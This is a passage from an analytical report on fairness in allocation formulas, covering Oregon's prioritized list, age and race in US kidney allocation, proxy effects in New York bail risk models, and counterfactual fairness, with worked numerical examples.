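Oregon went back to a formula of its own in the 2000s. State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology* describes a version that gives each treatment points for the harm the untreated condition does to healthy life, the suffering it causes, its effects on other people, and the vulnerability of those who have it. The total is multiplied by factors including the treatment's effectiveness. A disabling condition can therefore raise a treatment's score. Disability advocates remained suspicious. The National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) announced a study of QALYs in state Medicaid programmes, with Oregon as a case, but said the council did not oppose cost-effectiveness analysis in general. Two years later, Terdal urged legislators to ban QALYs from the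 ranking.

By November 2025 Oregon was moving away from its prioritized list. In COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025), one supporter of the list worried that politicians would decide what to cover, instead of doctors weighing the evidence.

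## United States kidney allocation: how age and race were limited by rule

The national system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors has mostly worked in the opposite order from Oregon, which asked the public for weights and faced the legal objection afterwards. Lawyers and committees first decided which facts about a patient could count, and people outside those groups did not rate the importance of those facts until 2022. Lifestyle and social worth were fairly easy to exclude, but age and race were harder because the ranking relies on medical formulas that already included them.

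### How the network ranks patients

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the waiting list under federal supervision. When a kidney becomes available, the network's computer ranks the patients who could use it, and a local organ procurement organisation offers the kidney to their hospitals in that order. The ranking starts with the kidney's quality, measured by the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which turns the donor's age, size and medical history into a percentage. A low percentage means the kidney should last a long time.

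Quality determines which patients get priority. OPTN (2022) went through the main groups with a committee workgroup that April:

| Patients with priority | KDPI of the kidneys |
|---|---|
| Adults in the top 20% for predicted survival | 0–20% |
| Children | 0–34% |
| People who once donated an organ themselves | 0–85% |
| People whose kidneys failed after a liver transplant | 21–100% |

Within each class, patients gain one point for every year they wait. Nobody in a lower class can overtake someone in a higher one, however long they have waited. Waiting time starts when a patient begins dialysis, or earlier if the patient is on the list and their kidneys filter an estimated 20 millilitres of blood per minute or less.

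### What the rules exclude

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires the transplant system to allocate organs equitably and "according to established medical criteria". A federal regulation known as the Final Rule adds that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) must seek the best use of donated organs, avoid wasting them, and promote patients' access to transplants. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars age discrimination in federally funded programmes, with exceptions. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* lists the network's own principles as utility, equity, and transparency and autonomy. Utility means the greatest net benefit, so it tends to favour patients who will live longest with a new kidney.

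Because the criteria must be medical, the ranking can't favour a chief executive over an unemployed person. It also ignores the cause of a patient's illness, including drug or alcohol addiction. The AMA's *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022), part of the medical profession's own code, also rejects social worth and "patient contribution to illness" as grounds for allocation. These rules would block the weight that participants in the kidney exchange study gave to past drinking.

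The ranking applies only to patients already on the waiting list. Hospitals decide whom to list, and they may first ask for a period without alcohol or drugs. OPTN's ethical guidance for this decision, *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, discusses life expectancy, organ failure caused by behaviour, and whether patients follow their treatment. An auditor who studied only the ranking would therefore find no weight on drinking, even if some hospitals had refused to list patients who drank.

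### From age matching to a survival score

Before the reform, waiting time largely determined who got a kidney. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) describes the waste this caused. Some older patients died only a few years after receiving a kidney that could have lasted much longer. Some younger patients outlived a kidney from an older donor and had to rejoin the waiting list.

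In 2008 the network suggested ranking patients by the years of life each would gain from a transplant. Participants at a public forum in January 2009 worried that this was too complex, and OPTN says the idea of age matching came from their advice. The network published the age-matching plan in February 2011. For most kidneys, it would have given preference to patients within 15 years of the donor's age.

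Federal officials warned that this could break the Age Discrimination Act. They accepted that age could stand in for medical facts, but thought the 15-year limit looked arbitrary, because patients 14 and 16 years apart in age from the donor don't differ much clinically. The network then dropped the plan. Eidelson attributes the objection to the health department's civil rights office, but the committee's chair, quoted in KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, attributed it to the Justice Department.

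Its replacement, which the network proposed in September 2012 and put into practice in December 2014, uses an Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score. The score has four inputs: age, time on dialysis, any previous transplant, and diabetes. Adults whose scores are in the best fifth get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. The committee expected its plan to add 8,380 years of life from each year's supply of kidneys.

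For an adult over 25 who has no diabetes, has never had a transplant and has not started dialysis, the formula comes down to:

raw score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.130

A lower score is better. The network resets the limit for the top fifth every year, and in April 2022 it set the limit at 1.5351 (OPTN, 2022). A 30-year-old of this kind scores 0.365. A 54-year-old scores 1.493 and gets priority, while a 55-year-old scores 1.540 and does not.

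### A lawful proxy, or the same feature again?

The Age Discrimination Act lets a programme consider age if this is necessary to its normal operation or to an objective stated in a statute. Under the regulations, age must be a reasonable measure of another characteristic that the programme needs to know and can't practicably measure in each person. The network's defence follows this test closely. Age predicts survival partly because it stands in for conditions such as heart disease, which the network's database didn't record. Survival matters to normal operation because the Final Rule requires the network to make the best use of organs.

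Eidelson finds this defence plausible but far from certain. The transplant statute says only that allocation must be equitable, and people disagree about whether that requires or forbids favouring those who will live longest. The health department had once considered the case of a medical school that rejected applicants aged 35 and over so that its graduates would practise for longer. It concluded that the school could not rely on the exception, which does not cover "broad notions of efficiency". The network has a better case than the school because avoiding waste is one of its written duties.

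The stronger objection is that if a 15-year limit is arbitrary because patients on either side of it are clinically alike, so is the new plan's distinction between the 54-year-old and the 55-year-old. Eidelson grants that the survival score probably predicts survival better than age alone. But the improvement comes from dialysis time, diabetes and previous transplants, so it can't justify including age. Eidelson suspects that officials deferred to the new score because it looked more medical, and calls this an "unfortunate triumph of form over substance".

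The change did narrow the use of age. Age matching would have covered most kidneys, while the survival score gives priority only for the best fifth. The new defence also relies on heart disease and similar conditions being impractical to measure. If the network began to record them, it would lose that defence and have to show what age still added. But the rule doesn't require it to collect those data, so the gap that justifies using age could last indefinitely.

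Eidelson also argues that the Act overlooks an important harm, which is that even an accurate rule can imply that old people are worth less. When the US Environmental Protection Agency put a lower value on saving people over 70, protesters wore price tags reading "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off" to one of its meetings. The 1986 federal task force whose report shaped the network had urged "utmost caution" about age for a similar reason. On this view, hiding age inside a medical score may help, because it makes the ranking look less like a judgment of people's worth, though it also makes age's influence harder for patients to see and dispute. Persad's argument that the young are worse off over a whole lifetime would justify favouring them more openly, but it doesn't fit a legal test that treats age as a stand-in for something else.

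### Race in the kidney-function formula

The ranking gave race no weight, but race affected it through waiting time. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the older formulas adjusted the result for race. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the adjustment raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16% to 18%, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

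Suppose two patients on the list, one white and one Black, have the same age, sex and blood test results, and the formula gives 18 for both before the race adjustment. The white patient qualifies for waiting time, because 18 is below the limit of 20. The adjustment multiplies the Black patient's estimate by 1.16, raising it to 20.9, so the Black patient has to get sicker before accruing waiting time.

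The bias came from how the system measured waiting time. A basic audit of the ranking would have missed it, because Black and white patients with equal recorded waiting times got equal points.

In 2021 two kidney organisations recommended a formula that uses only creatinine, age and sex. OPTN's board banned race-based formulas on 27 June 2022, and OPTN gives 27 July as the date the ban took effect. The ban protected future patients but did not restore the waiting time that patients already on the list had lost.

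The network therefore proposed restoring the lost waiting time. According to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2022), the proposal drew 199 comments and originally let hospitals choose whether to take part. The final policy required the correction. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive eGFR Calculations* records a unanimous vote on 5 December 2022 and a start date of 5 January 2023.

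UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from the contractor that ran the network, explains the procedure. Each hospital had to:

1. identify Black patients whose starting date depended on a race-based formula;
2. check whether a race-neutral formula showed that they should have qualified sooner;
3. apply to the network for the missing time.

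Hospitals had a year to do this. By 3 January 2024 they also had to confirm that they had told all their listed patients about the policy, according to OPTN's *6-Month Waiting Time Modification 1-Year Race-Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report*.

The correction used race to identify patients whom the old formula could have harmed. It credited each patient with only the delay that the hospital could demonstrate, rather than giving every Black patient a fixed bonus. Hospitals needed a record of race to know whose estimates to recalculate. Whether the law permits race-conscious corrections more generally is a separate question, which also arises in medical admissions and lending.

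More than 21,000 people regained waiting time, just over a year and a half on average, according to the American Kidney Fund. That much time is worth about one and a half points within a class. A study published in March 2026 linked the policy to about five more transplants among Black patients for every 1,000 listings. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) describes the study's design as quasi-experimental. The researchers could not assign the policy to hospitals at random, so other changes in the same period may account for some of the increase.

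### Race in the donor index

Race also affected the grading of donated kidneys. The KDPI raised a kidney's estimated risk of failure by about 20% if the donor was Black. Hospitals turn down kidneys with poor grades more often, so the adjustment could waste organs that patients needed.

A gene called APOL1 is part of the medical explanation. Some variants raise the risk of kidney disease and are more common in people with West African ancestry, but most Black donors don't carry the high-risk combination, so race was a crude substitute for a genetic test. Researchers found that removing race from the index, or replacing it with APOL1, made no significant difference to its predictions. The network removed race in October 2024.

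Both the donor index and the survival score still use age. Eidelson notes that Congress regarded racial distinctions in federally funded programmes as necessarily arbitrary but thought that age "may often be a reasonable distinction". There is also a statistical reason to treat the two differently, since dropping race barely affected the donor index's predictive performance, whereas dropping age would remove one of the survival score's main predictors.

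### Asking for weights after fixing the list

The network planned to replace its classes with a points system called continuous distribution. A patient's score for a particular kidney would be:

score = sum of (weight × rating × donor modifier)

The rating measures how far an attribute applies to the patient, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The donor modifier can switch an attribute off for some kidneys. For example, a patient whose kidneys failed after a liver transplant would get the full points for that attribute if the donor kidney's KDPI was 21% or more, and none if it was lower.

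Committees spent 2020 and 2021 choosing the attributes and checking them against the transplant statute and the Final Rule. In August 2021, Larkin and White (2021) released the plan and its legal analysis for comment in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Concept Paper*. By November there were ten attributes, listed in Healio's *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021). Race, drinking, criminal record and social contribution were not among them.

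The network opened its values exercise on 27 January 2022. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 431 people compared pairs of patient profiles and rated how much more important one was than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). This scale let participants express indifference or the strength of a preference, which a forced choice doesn't allow.

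The method, known as the analytic hierarchy process, turns these ratios into weights that add up to 100%. Suppose someone rates urgency four times as important as waiting time, waiting time twice as important as nearness, and urgency eight times as important as nearness. The weights are then in the ratio 8:2:1, or about 73%, 18% and 9%.

Putting the group's pairwise preferences together gives this order:

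| Rank | Patient profile |
|---|---|
| 1 | Medically urgent, with no access to dialysis |
| 2 | Extremely hard to match biologically |
| 3 (tie) | Under 18 |
| 3 (tie) | Previously a living donor |
| 5 | Excellent match for longevity |
| 6 | Waiting a long time, such as 10 to 15 years |
| 7 | Needs a kidney after a liver transplant |
| 8 | Very near the donor's hospital |

The profile in seventh place received close to 6% of the total weight. The network treated such figures only as a starting point, and Larkin and White (2022), in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, say that the results were meant to guide the choice of weights without dictating it. In the simulation closest to the exercise's results, the network gave 10% to transplant outcomes (tissue matching and longevity together) and 10% to nearness. Nearness had finished last in the exercise, below the profile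 with 6%, so the committees evidently did not copy the participants' weights.

Staff at transplant hospitals made up 65% of participants in the exercise, patients 10%, and the general public 1%, or about four people. Larkin also published a version that gave each of the six groups equal weight. This reduces the hospitals' influence, but one member of the public then counts as much as about 65 hospital professionals. The groups' priorities differed somewhat. Patients and the public put more weight on previous living donors and less on urgency than others did, and organ procurement staff put more on nearness, which makes their work easier.

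Participants considered two patients who differed only in the attributes in question, and they could give points only to attributes on the list. Some raised other considerations in their comments. One wanted to know whether a patient's behaviour had contributed to the medical urgency. Another wanted less priority for patients who were hard to match because they had not followed earlier treatment. These comments could not add a new weight, but the concerns behind them may have led participants to rate urgency or biology lower.

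Fixing the list of permitted features stops people from awarding points for social worth directly, but their views about social worth can still affect the weight they give to a permitted feature. One participant favoured children because they had a better chance of "making positive changes to our world", which is a judgment of social worth. Another thought that previous donors were the "most deserving" people on the waiting list. The committees had separate reasons for both priorities, including children's medical needs and the wish to encourage donation.

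Waiting time raised a similar problem for race. At the April 2022 workgroup, a member asked for the data by race. Staff from the national transplant registry replied that Black patients tended to join the list after already waiting a long time, because doctors referred them late. A scale that gave fewer points for each extra year after a long wait could therefore disadvantage them without mentioning race. The kidney committee chose a scale with no ceiling, partly because long waits often reflect poor access to care. The health department's removal of disparate impact from its civil rights regulations in July 2026 weakens the legal pressure to ask such questions, though the network can still ask them.

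### Age in the planned points system

The kidney committee also decided to extend the survival score beyond the best fifth of kidneys. Its rating for longevity, with both percentages written as fractions, was:

rating = 0.5 + 2 × (EPTS − 0.5) × (KDPI − 0.5)

A low EPTS percentage means a long expected survival. The formula gives these ratings:

| Patient | Excellent kidney (KDPI 10%) | Average kidney (KDPI 50%) | Poor kidney (KDPI 90%) |
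|---|---|---|---|
| Long expected survival (EPTS 10%) | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Short expected survival (EPTS 90%) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

This would remove the abrupt change between ages 54 and 55, since one more year of age would change the rating only slightly. But age would then affect the allocation of nearly all kidneys. The donor's age raises the KDPI and the patient's age raises the EPTS, so the formula would tend to match patients with donors of similar age. This is close to what the network proposed in 2011, but without the 15-year limit that officials had called arbitrary.

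The size of the effect would depend on the weight given to longevity. If longevity got half of the 10% weight for transplant outcomes, the 0.64 gap between the two patients would be worth 3.2 points out of 100. In another simulation, the network raised the weight for transplant outcomes to 40%, which would make the same gap worth 12.8 points.

### The pause

The points system has not replaced the classes. In 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, found problems with kidneys and other organs going to patients out of list order. HRSA reports in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected these problems. By January 2026 a working group had drafted a definition of an "offer", a faster procedure for hard-to-place kidneys, and ways to improve compliance.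 According to OPTN (2026), the group was moving on to implementation plans in March, and HRSA (2026) reports that the board heard further updates in April.

The rules on age, race and lifestyle control the order of the list, but when an organ procurement organisation skips patients to place a kidney quickly, its staff or the receiving hospital choose who gets it. HRSA now produces internal compliance reports on all 55 of these organisations. The reports would have to compare the age and race of skipped patients with those of recipients to detect whether skipping disproportionately affects older or Black patients.

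## New York bail predictions: removing race from the weights

Deleting race from a formula, as the transplant network did, can leave a proxy effect. Yang and Dobbie show how to calculate that effect and remove it, using predictions about which defendants in New York City would miss a court date. They build on a method from *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011), which illustrated it with data from a US programme for profiling unemployed workers.

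In New York, a judge decides at a hearing of about six minutes whether to release a defendant before trial. During the years that Yang and Dobbie studied, the law let judges consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. Many American courts give judges a computer-generated risk score to help them decide. Yang and Dobbie examined eight scoring tools for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, and found that all of them exclude race and include criminal history. The US Parole Commission dropped employment and education from its score because they were "heavily correlated with race", but it kept prior convictions, which also correlate with race.

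### How deleting race changes the other weights

Suppose the risk of missing court follows this formula:

risk = b₀ + b₁ × (features unrelated to race) + b₂ × record + b₃ × Black

"Record" is 1 for a defendant with a criminal record and 0 for anyone else, and "Black" works the same way. The direct weight on race is b₃. A criminal record also carries some information about race, which a second formula describes:

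Black = a₀ + a × record

The slope, a, is the difference between the share of Black people among defendants with a record and the share among those without. If the analyst leaves race out of the model, the record stands in for it. Putting the second formula into the first gives:

risk = (b₀ + b₃a₀) + b₁ × (features unrelated to race) + (b₂ + b₃a) × record

Removing race changes the weight on a record from b₂ to b₂ + b₃a, and the added b₃a is the proxy effect. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Tschantz traces its use in debates about proxies back to at least a US Federal Trade Commission report. The result follows from arithmetic, so it holds whether or not a record causes anyone to miss court. The proxy effect disappears only if race has no weight of its own (b₃ = 0) or is uncorrelated with the record (a = 0).

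Yang and Dobbie illustrate this with an invented set of 50 Black and 50 white defendants. Their published weights imply these numbers:

| Group | With a record | Of these, miss court | Without a record | Of these, miss court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| White | 15 | 10 | 35 | 0 |

If the model includes race, a record adds 0.541 to a defendant's predicted risk and being Black adds 0.330. Without race, the weight on a record is the difference between the rates at which people with and without a record miss court. Of the 55 people with a record, 45 miss court (0.818), compared with 5 of the 45 without one (0.111), so the weight rises to 0.707. Black people make up 40/55 of those with a record and 10/45 of those without, so the slope is 0.505, and the formula gives the same weight, 0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505 = 0.707, allowing for rounding.

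The extra 0.166 comes from race, but it raises the predicted risk of everyone with a record, including the 15 white defendants who have one.

### Three ways to remove the proxy effect

**Dropping everything that correlates with race** removes the proxy effect completely, but often leaves little to predict with. In the invented data it leaves nothing, so every defendant gets the same predicted risk of 50%.

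**Fit with race, then give everyone the average.** This is Pope and Sydnor's approach, and it has two steps:

1. The analyst fits the model with race included, so that the weight on a record stays at 0.541.
2. To predict a new defendant's risk, the analyst enters the defendant's real record but the average value of race, which is 0.5 in the invented data.

Race then adds 0.165 to every defendant's predicted risk. The prediction is 0.203 for anyone without a record and 0.744 for anyone with one, and making it doesn't require knowing the new defendant's race. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination: Train Then Mask* (2018) presents a similar procedure for machine learning. Unlike counterfactual fairness, it doesn't require anyone to state what race causes.

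The analyst can estimate the weights from white defendants only and apply them to everyone. In the invented data, 10 of the 15 white defendants with a record miss court and none of the white defendants without one do, so the weight on having a record is 0.667. Yang and Dobbie suggest this method for cases where biased policing has made Black defendants' records less reliable. They acknowledge that the choice of baseline group is a value judgment, and that an analyst could equally well fit the model on Black defendants.

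The models give these average predictions for the two groups:

| Model | Weight on a record | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 0.541 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Race deleted | 0.707 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Race included, then averaged | 0.541 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Fitted on white defendants | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The article rounds the 0.68 down to 0.67. A gap remains in every row because more of the Black defendants have a record. Yang and Dobbie don't count this gap as unwarranted, since it no longer depends on race as such. They say they know of no systematic way to correct for discrimination in the records. The model fitted on white defendants also underestimates risk, predicting that 37% of all defendants will miss court when half do.

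The bottom three models would release the same people if a judge released the safest defendants first. Each ranks everyone without a record ahead of everyone with one, and a larger or smaller weight on the record doesn't change that order. A proxy effect changes the ranking only when the inflated feature is weighed against other features, as it is in real data.

### What changed in New York

Yang and Dobbie tested the methods on 264,379 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released before trial. About 16% of the Black defendants and 10% of the white defendants missed a court date. The model used 11 features similar to those in a well-known bail tool from the foundation Arnold Ventures. All of them correlated with race, so dropping every correlate would have left the model with no features.

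The next table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to the predicted risk of missing court:

| Feature | Race included | Race deleted | White defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being ten years older | −2.6 | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Each earlier failure to appear | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| Drink-driving charge | −6.4 | −7.2 | −4.2 |
| Drug charge | −3.8 | −3.9 | −0.2 |
| Property charge | −1.3 | −1.5 | +2.6 |

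Being Black added 3.5 points when the model included race. Removing race changed the other weights much less than in the invented example, where the weight on a criminal record grew by almost a third. In New York the weight on earlier failures to appear hardly changed. The biggest change was for drink-driving, a charge faced by 12% of white defendants but only 4% of Black defendants. The charge seemed to make a defendant safer partly because defendants who faced it were more likely to be white.

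The formula also applies with several features, but the slope a then compares defendants who match on all the other features. For drink-driving, −7.2 = −6.4 + 3.5a, so a is about −0.23. Defendants charged with drink-driving were about 23 percentage points less likely to be Black than otherwise similar defendants without that charge.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated what would happen if judges released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

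| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Race included, then averaged | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black defendants made up 76% of the sample. Deleting race alone raised their share of releases by 5.9 percentage points, and also removing the proxy effect added only 0.9 points. That second gain fell to 0.4 points when judges released 70% of defendants and almost disappeared at 90%. At 70%, the model fitted on white defendants released a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than the model with race deleted.

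The article estimates that averaging race instead of deleting it would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants over the five years and led to 76 more missed court appearances. Both figures look about twice as high as they should be. They appear to apply the differences between the models to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, although only half of those defendants would have gone free. The published percentages imply about 1,700 more Black defendants released and about 40 more missed appearances. Even so, averaging race instead of deleting it would have reduced accuracy very little.

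### The same calculation for moral judgments

A value model can acquire a proxy effect in the same way. Imagine a hospital committee that has rated patients waiting for a kidney, and whose ratings follow this rule:

priority = 60 − 10 × drinking − 8 × group

"Drinking" is 1 for a heavy drinker, and "group" is 1 for a member of a racial group that the committee marks down. The hospital wants to learn from the ratings but exclude group membership. Of the 40 patients in its files, 20 are heavy drinkers. Fifteen of the heavy drinkers belong to the group, as do 5 of the other 20 patients. The slope of group on drinking is therefore 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

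If the analyst deletes the group feature and fits the model again, the weight on drinking becomes −10 + (−8 × 0.5), or −14. If the analyst instead fits the model with the group feature and then enters its average value, 0.5, for everyone, the weight on drinking stays at −10. Every patient then loses the same 4 points, which doesn't affect their order.

| Patient | Committee's rating | Group deleted | Group included, then averaged |
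|---|---|---|---|
| Non-drinker, outside the group | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Non-drinker, in the group | 52 | 58 | 56 |
| Drinker, outside the group | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| Drinker, in the group | 42 | 44 | 46 |

Deleting the group gives equal scores to patients who differ only in group, so an auditor who compared such patients would find nothing wrong. But every drinker now loses an extra 4 points because most drinkers in the files belong to the group. Those points can decide who gets a kidney. If the model also gives 2 points for each year of waiting, a drinker who has waited six years longer than a non-drinker gains 12 points, which outweighs the original penalty of 10 but not the new one of 14.

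In the committee's own ratings, patients in the group score an average of 13 points lower than other patients. Deleting group membership reduces the gap to 7 points and averaging reduces it to 5, so deletion alone achieves most of the reduction, as in New York. The last 5 points remain because more patients in the group drink, and removing this remaining gap would require a separate decision about whether drinking should count.

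The formula shows why a balanced survey avoids the proxy effect. With equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, half of the drinkers and half of the non-drinkers belong to the group. The slope is then zero, so the weight on drinking is −10 + (−8 × 0), or −10, even if the analyst later removes group membership. The Moral Machine got nearly the same balance by setting its factors at random. An analyst working from records of past decisions can't choose the mix of patients.

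This arithmetic is exact when people give ratings and the model is additive. In a Bradley-Terry model, deleting a feature that influenced people's choices also shrinks the other weights somewhat, because the feature's influence then looks like random noise. But in a balanced survey, the weight on drinking still doesn't absorb the group's weight.

Balance also helps because fitting with the group works only if the data contain enough drinkers outside the group and enough non-drinkers in it. If the drinkers and the group were the same people, the data could not show whether the committee objected to the drinking or to the group. Tschantz describes a similar difficulty in checking for proxies, where two equally informative features can each look like a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor starts with. Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into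 Public Enforcement*, studied the use of consumer data to choose restaurants for food-safety inspections, which could disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. They found that Pope and Sydnor's method was less effective where the groups had very different features, because the model had to extrapolate to combinations it had little data on.

### Prejudice that stays in the permitted weights

The calculation separates the weight on drinking from the weight on the group, but it can't show why people penalise drinking. Suppose the committee would take off 6 points for drinking on medical grounds, but takes off 10 from every drinker, in the group or not, because its members think of drinking as typical of the group and despise it for that reason. Fitting the weights with group membership included then gives drinking a weight of −10, and so does a balanced survey, although 4 of those points come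 from prejudice.

In bail prediction, the corresponding weight describes how often people with a record missed court. Prejudice can distort it through how officials made the records or recorded the outcomes, but not through anyone's opinion of people with records. In a value model, the weight reflects respondents' opinions. A researcher could look for prejudice in it by asking respondents for their reasons, or by comparing the weight on drinking with the weight on an equally unhealthy habit that people don't associate with the group. Neither test would be conclusive, since people may not know or admit why they object to a habit.

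Blinding creates a different problem, because judges can guess what the researcher has hidden. Suppose a survey mentions drinking but not group, and respondents believe, correctly, that 75% of drinkers and 25% of non-drinkers belong to the group. If they mark patients down in proportion to that suspicion, a drinker loses 4 more points than a non-drinker (8 × 0.5). The weight on drinking is again −14, but the analyst can't correct it by adding the group to the model, because the imaginary patients have no recorded group. Adding the true group wouldn't help with real patients either, since the respondents were reacting to their guesses. If respondents held an exaggerated stereotype and believed the shares were 95% and 5%, the weight on drinking would be −17.2.

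In such a survey, it is better to state the group openly, balance it against the other features, and remove its weight afterwards. People may be guarded when a survey mentions race, as the ventilator studies suggested, but that would distort the measured weight on race, which the analyst will discard anyway. The greater danger is that people trying to appear fair also become more lenient about drinking. A researcher could check whether respondents are guessing the group by stating each patient's group to a random half of them and omitting it for the rest. If the weight on drinking were −10 when the group was stated and −14 when it was omitted, guesses about the group would be a likely explanation for the difference.

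The method also assumes that people apply the other weights equally to everyone. In New York, the relationship between the features and missed court dates differed by race. Being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.6 points in the model for all defendants, but by 1.2 points in the model for white defendants. A property charge was associated with lower risk in the model for all defendants but higher risk in the one for white defendants.

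Suppose respondents deduct 5 points for drinking when a patient is outside the group and 15 when the patient is in it. In a balanced survey, a model with a single weight on drinking sets that weight to −10, and averaging over group membership doesn't change it. The respondents' harshness towards the group is still in the model, but now it affects all drinkers. Fitting only on patients outside the group would give a weight of −5 and extend the same leniency to everyone. This works well if respondents judge patients outside the group fairly. But if they excuse drinking in people who resemble them, −5 could be too lenient, and we can't tell from the answers alone which weight is right.

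The legal scholar Talia Gillis pointed out a difficulty with more flexible models. Some machine-learning methods select features automatically, and may include race when trained on one sample but leave it out when trained on another. Yang and Dobbie reply that an analyst can first subtract from each feature the part that race predicts, then use the adjusted features both to train the model and to make predictions.

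This variant differs from averaging. In the invented bail data, 30% of white and 80% of Black defendants have a record, so a record would count as 0.7 for a white defendant and 0.2 for a Black defendant. With a weight of 0.541, the white defendant's predicted risk would be 0.27 higher, although both have a record. The analyst would also need to know each new defendant's race. Anyone using a neural network as a value model would have to decide whether that is acceptable or find another way to keep race out of the predictions.

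### A correction that needs the truth

Yang and Dobbie's main methods treat criminal records as unbiased, while a newer method tries to correct for bias in them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, had found that two models of New York bail cases, a sophisticated machine-learning model and a simpler regression, discriminated against Black defendants even though the training data left out race.

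In later work, the same researchers compared Black and white defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning the same tendency to miss court or be arrested again if released. A risk score discriminates, on their definition, if it is higher on average for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, break this difference down by feature:

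discrimination = sum of (racial gap in the feature × weight on the feature)

The racial gap in a feature is the difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning they are equally likely to offend or miss court. For example, suppose biased policing makes Black defendants 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction than such white defendants. If a conviction adds 0.2 to the score, the gap contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to discrimination. The method subtracts the gap from each Black defendant's value for that feature and then fits a new model to the adjusted features.

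Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues estimated this using lenient judges, who release at least 85% of defendants. Because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, these judges' results give a good idea of what would happen if everyone were released. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the new model removed the difference.

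The new model also reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%, which Arnold and colleagues call a rare "free lunch". The gain came from accounting for the detained defendants, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the discrimination offset a little of that reduction.

The method depends on a true outcome. Arnold and colleagues warn that adjusting features for race without accounting for misconduct potential will generally fail to remove discrimination as they define it, unless race is unrelated to that potential. In a value model, the equivalent of misconduct potential would be the priority a patient really deserves, which nobody can observe. The committee's ratings can't replace it, because a model that reproduced them exactly would give equal scores to patients with equal ratings, and so would pass the test while still taking 8 points from everyone in the group.

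The method could still improve the factual part of a value model. Survival after a transplant can be observed, but only for patients who received a kidney, just as bail records show the behaviour only of defendants whom judges released. A hospital could use the method to correct its survival predictions for racial bias, and then ask people how much expected survival should count.

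## Law school grades: counterfactual fairness

After Yang and Dobbie removed race from their invented bail data, Black defendants still had a higher average predicted risk, because more of them had criminal records. Whether a fair score may use those records depends partly on why more Black defendants have them. If heavier policing of Black people produced some of the records, a Black defendant with a record might have had none if he had been white. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues based a definition of fairness on this comparison and tested it on the grades of American law students.

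### The definition

A causal model is a set of equations describing how each fact about a person comes about. Its variables include observable features, such as race or income, and background factors that the observable features don't cause. A causal graph is a diagram of the model, with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give a small example. A tax authority predicts fraud from people's incomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nationality affects income like this:

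income = 0.5 + 0.2 × local + background

"Local" is 1 for a local person and 0 for an immigrant. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9. Working out what his income would have been as an immigrant takes three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. **Abduction.** Use the facts about Bob to find his background factor, which is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. **Action.** Change "local" from 1 to 0.
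3. **Prediction.** Recalculate everything that nationality affects, keeping Bob's background factor. His income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The authority treats Bob fairly if it would give the same fraud score to a local with an income of 0.9 and an immigrant with an income of 0.7. Comparing Bob with an immigrant whose income is also 0.9 is a different test, because that immigrant's background factor is 0.4.

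Kusner and colleagues' definition covers any excluded feature A, other features X and score Ŷ. For a person with A = a and X = x, the score is counterfactually fair if this holds for every possible score y and every other value a′ of the excluded feature:

P(Ŷ would be y if A were a | x, a) = P(Ŷ would be y if A were a′ | x, a)

Both sides of the definition start from the same facts, x and a, so they describe the same person. The definition uses probabilities because those facts often narrow down the background factors without fixing them. The definition also has to hold for each individual, because a rule about averages would allow a score that favoured half the members of a group and penalised the other half.

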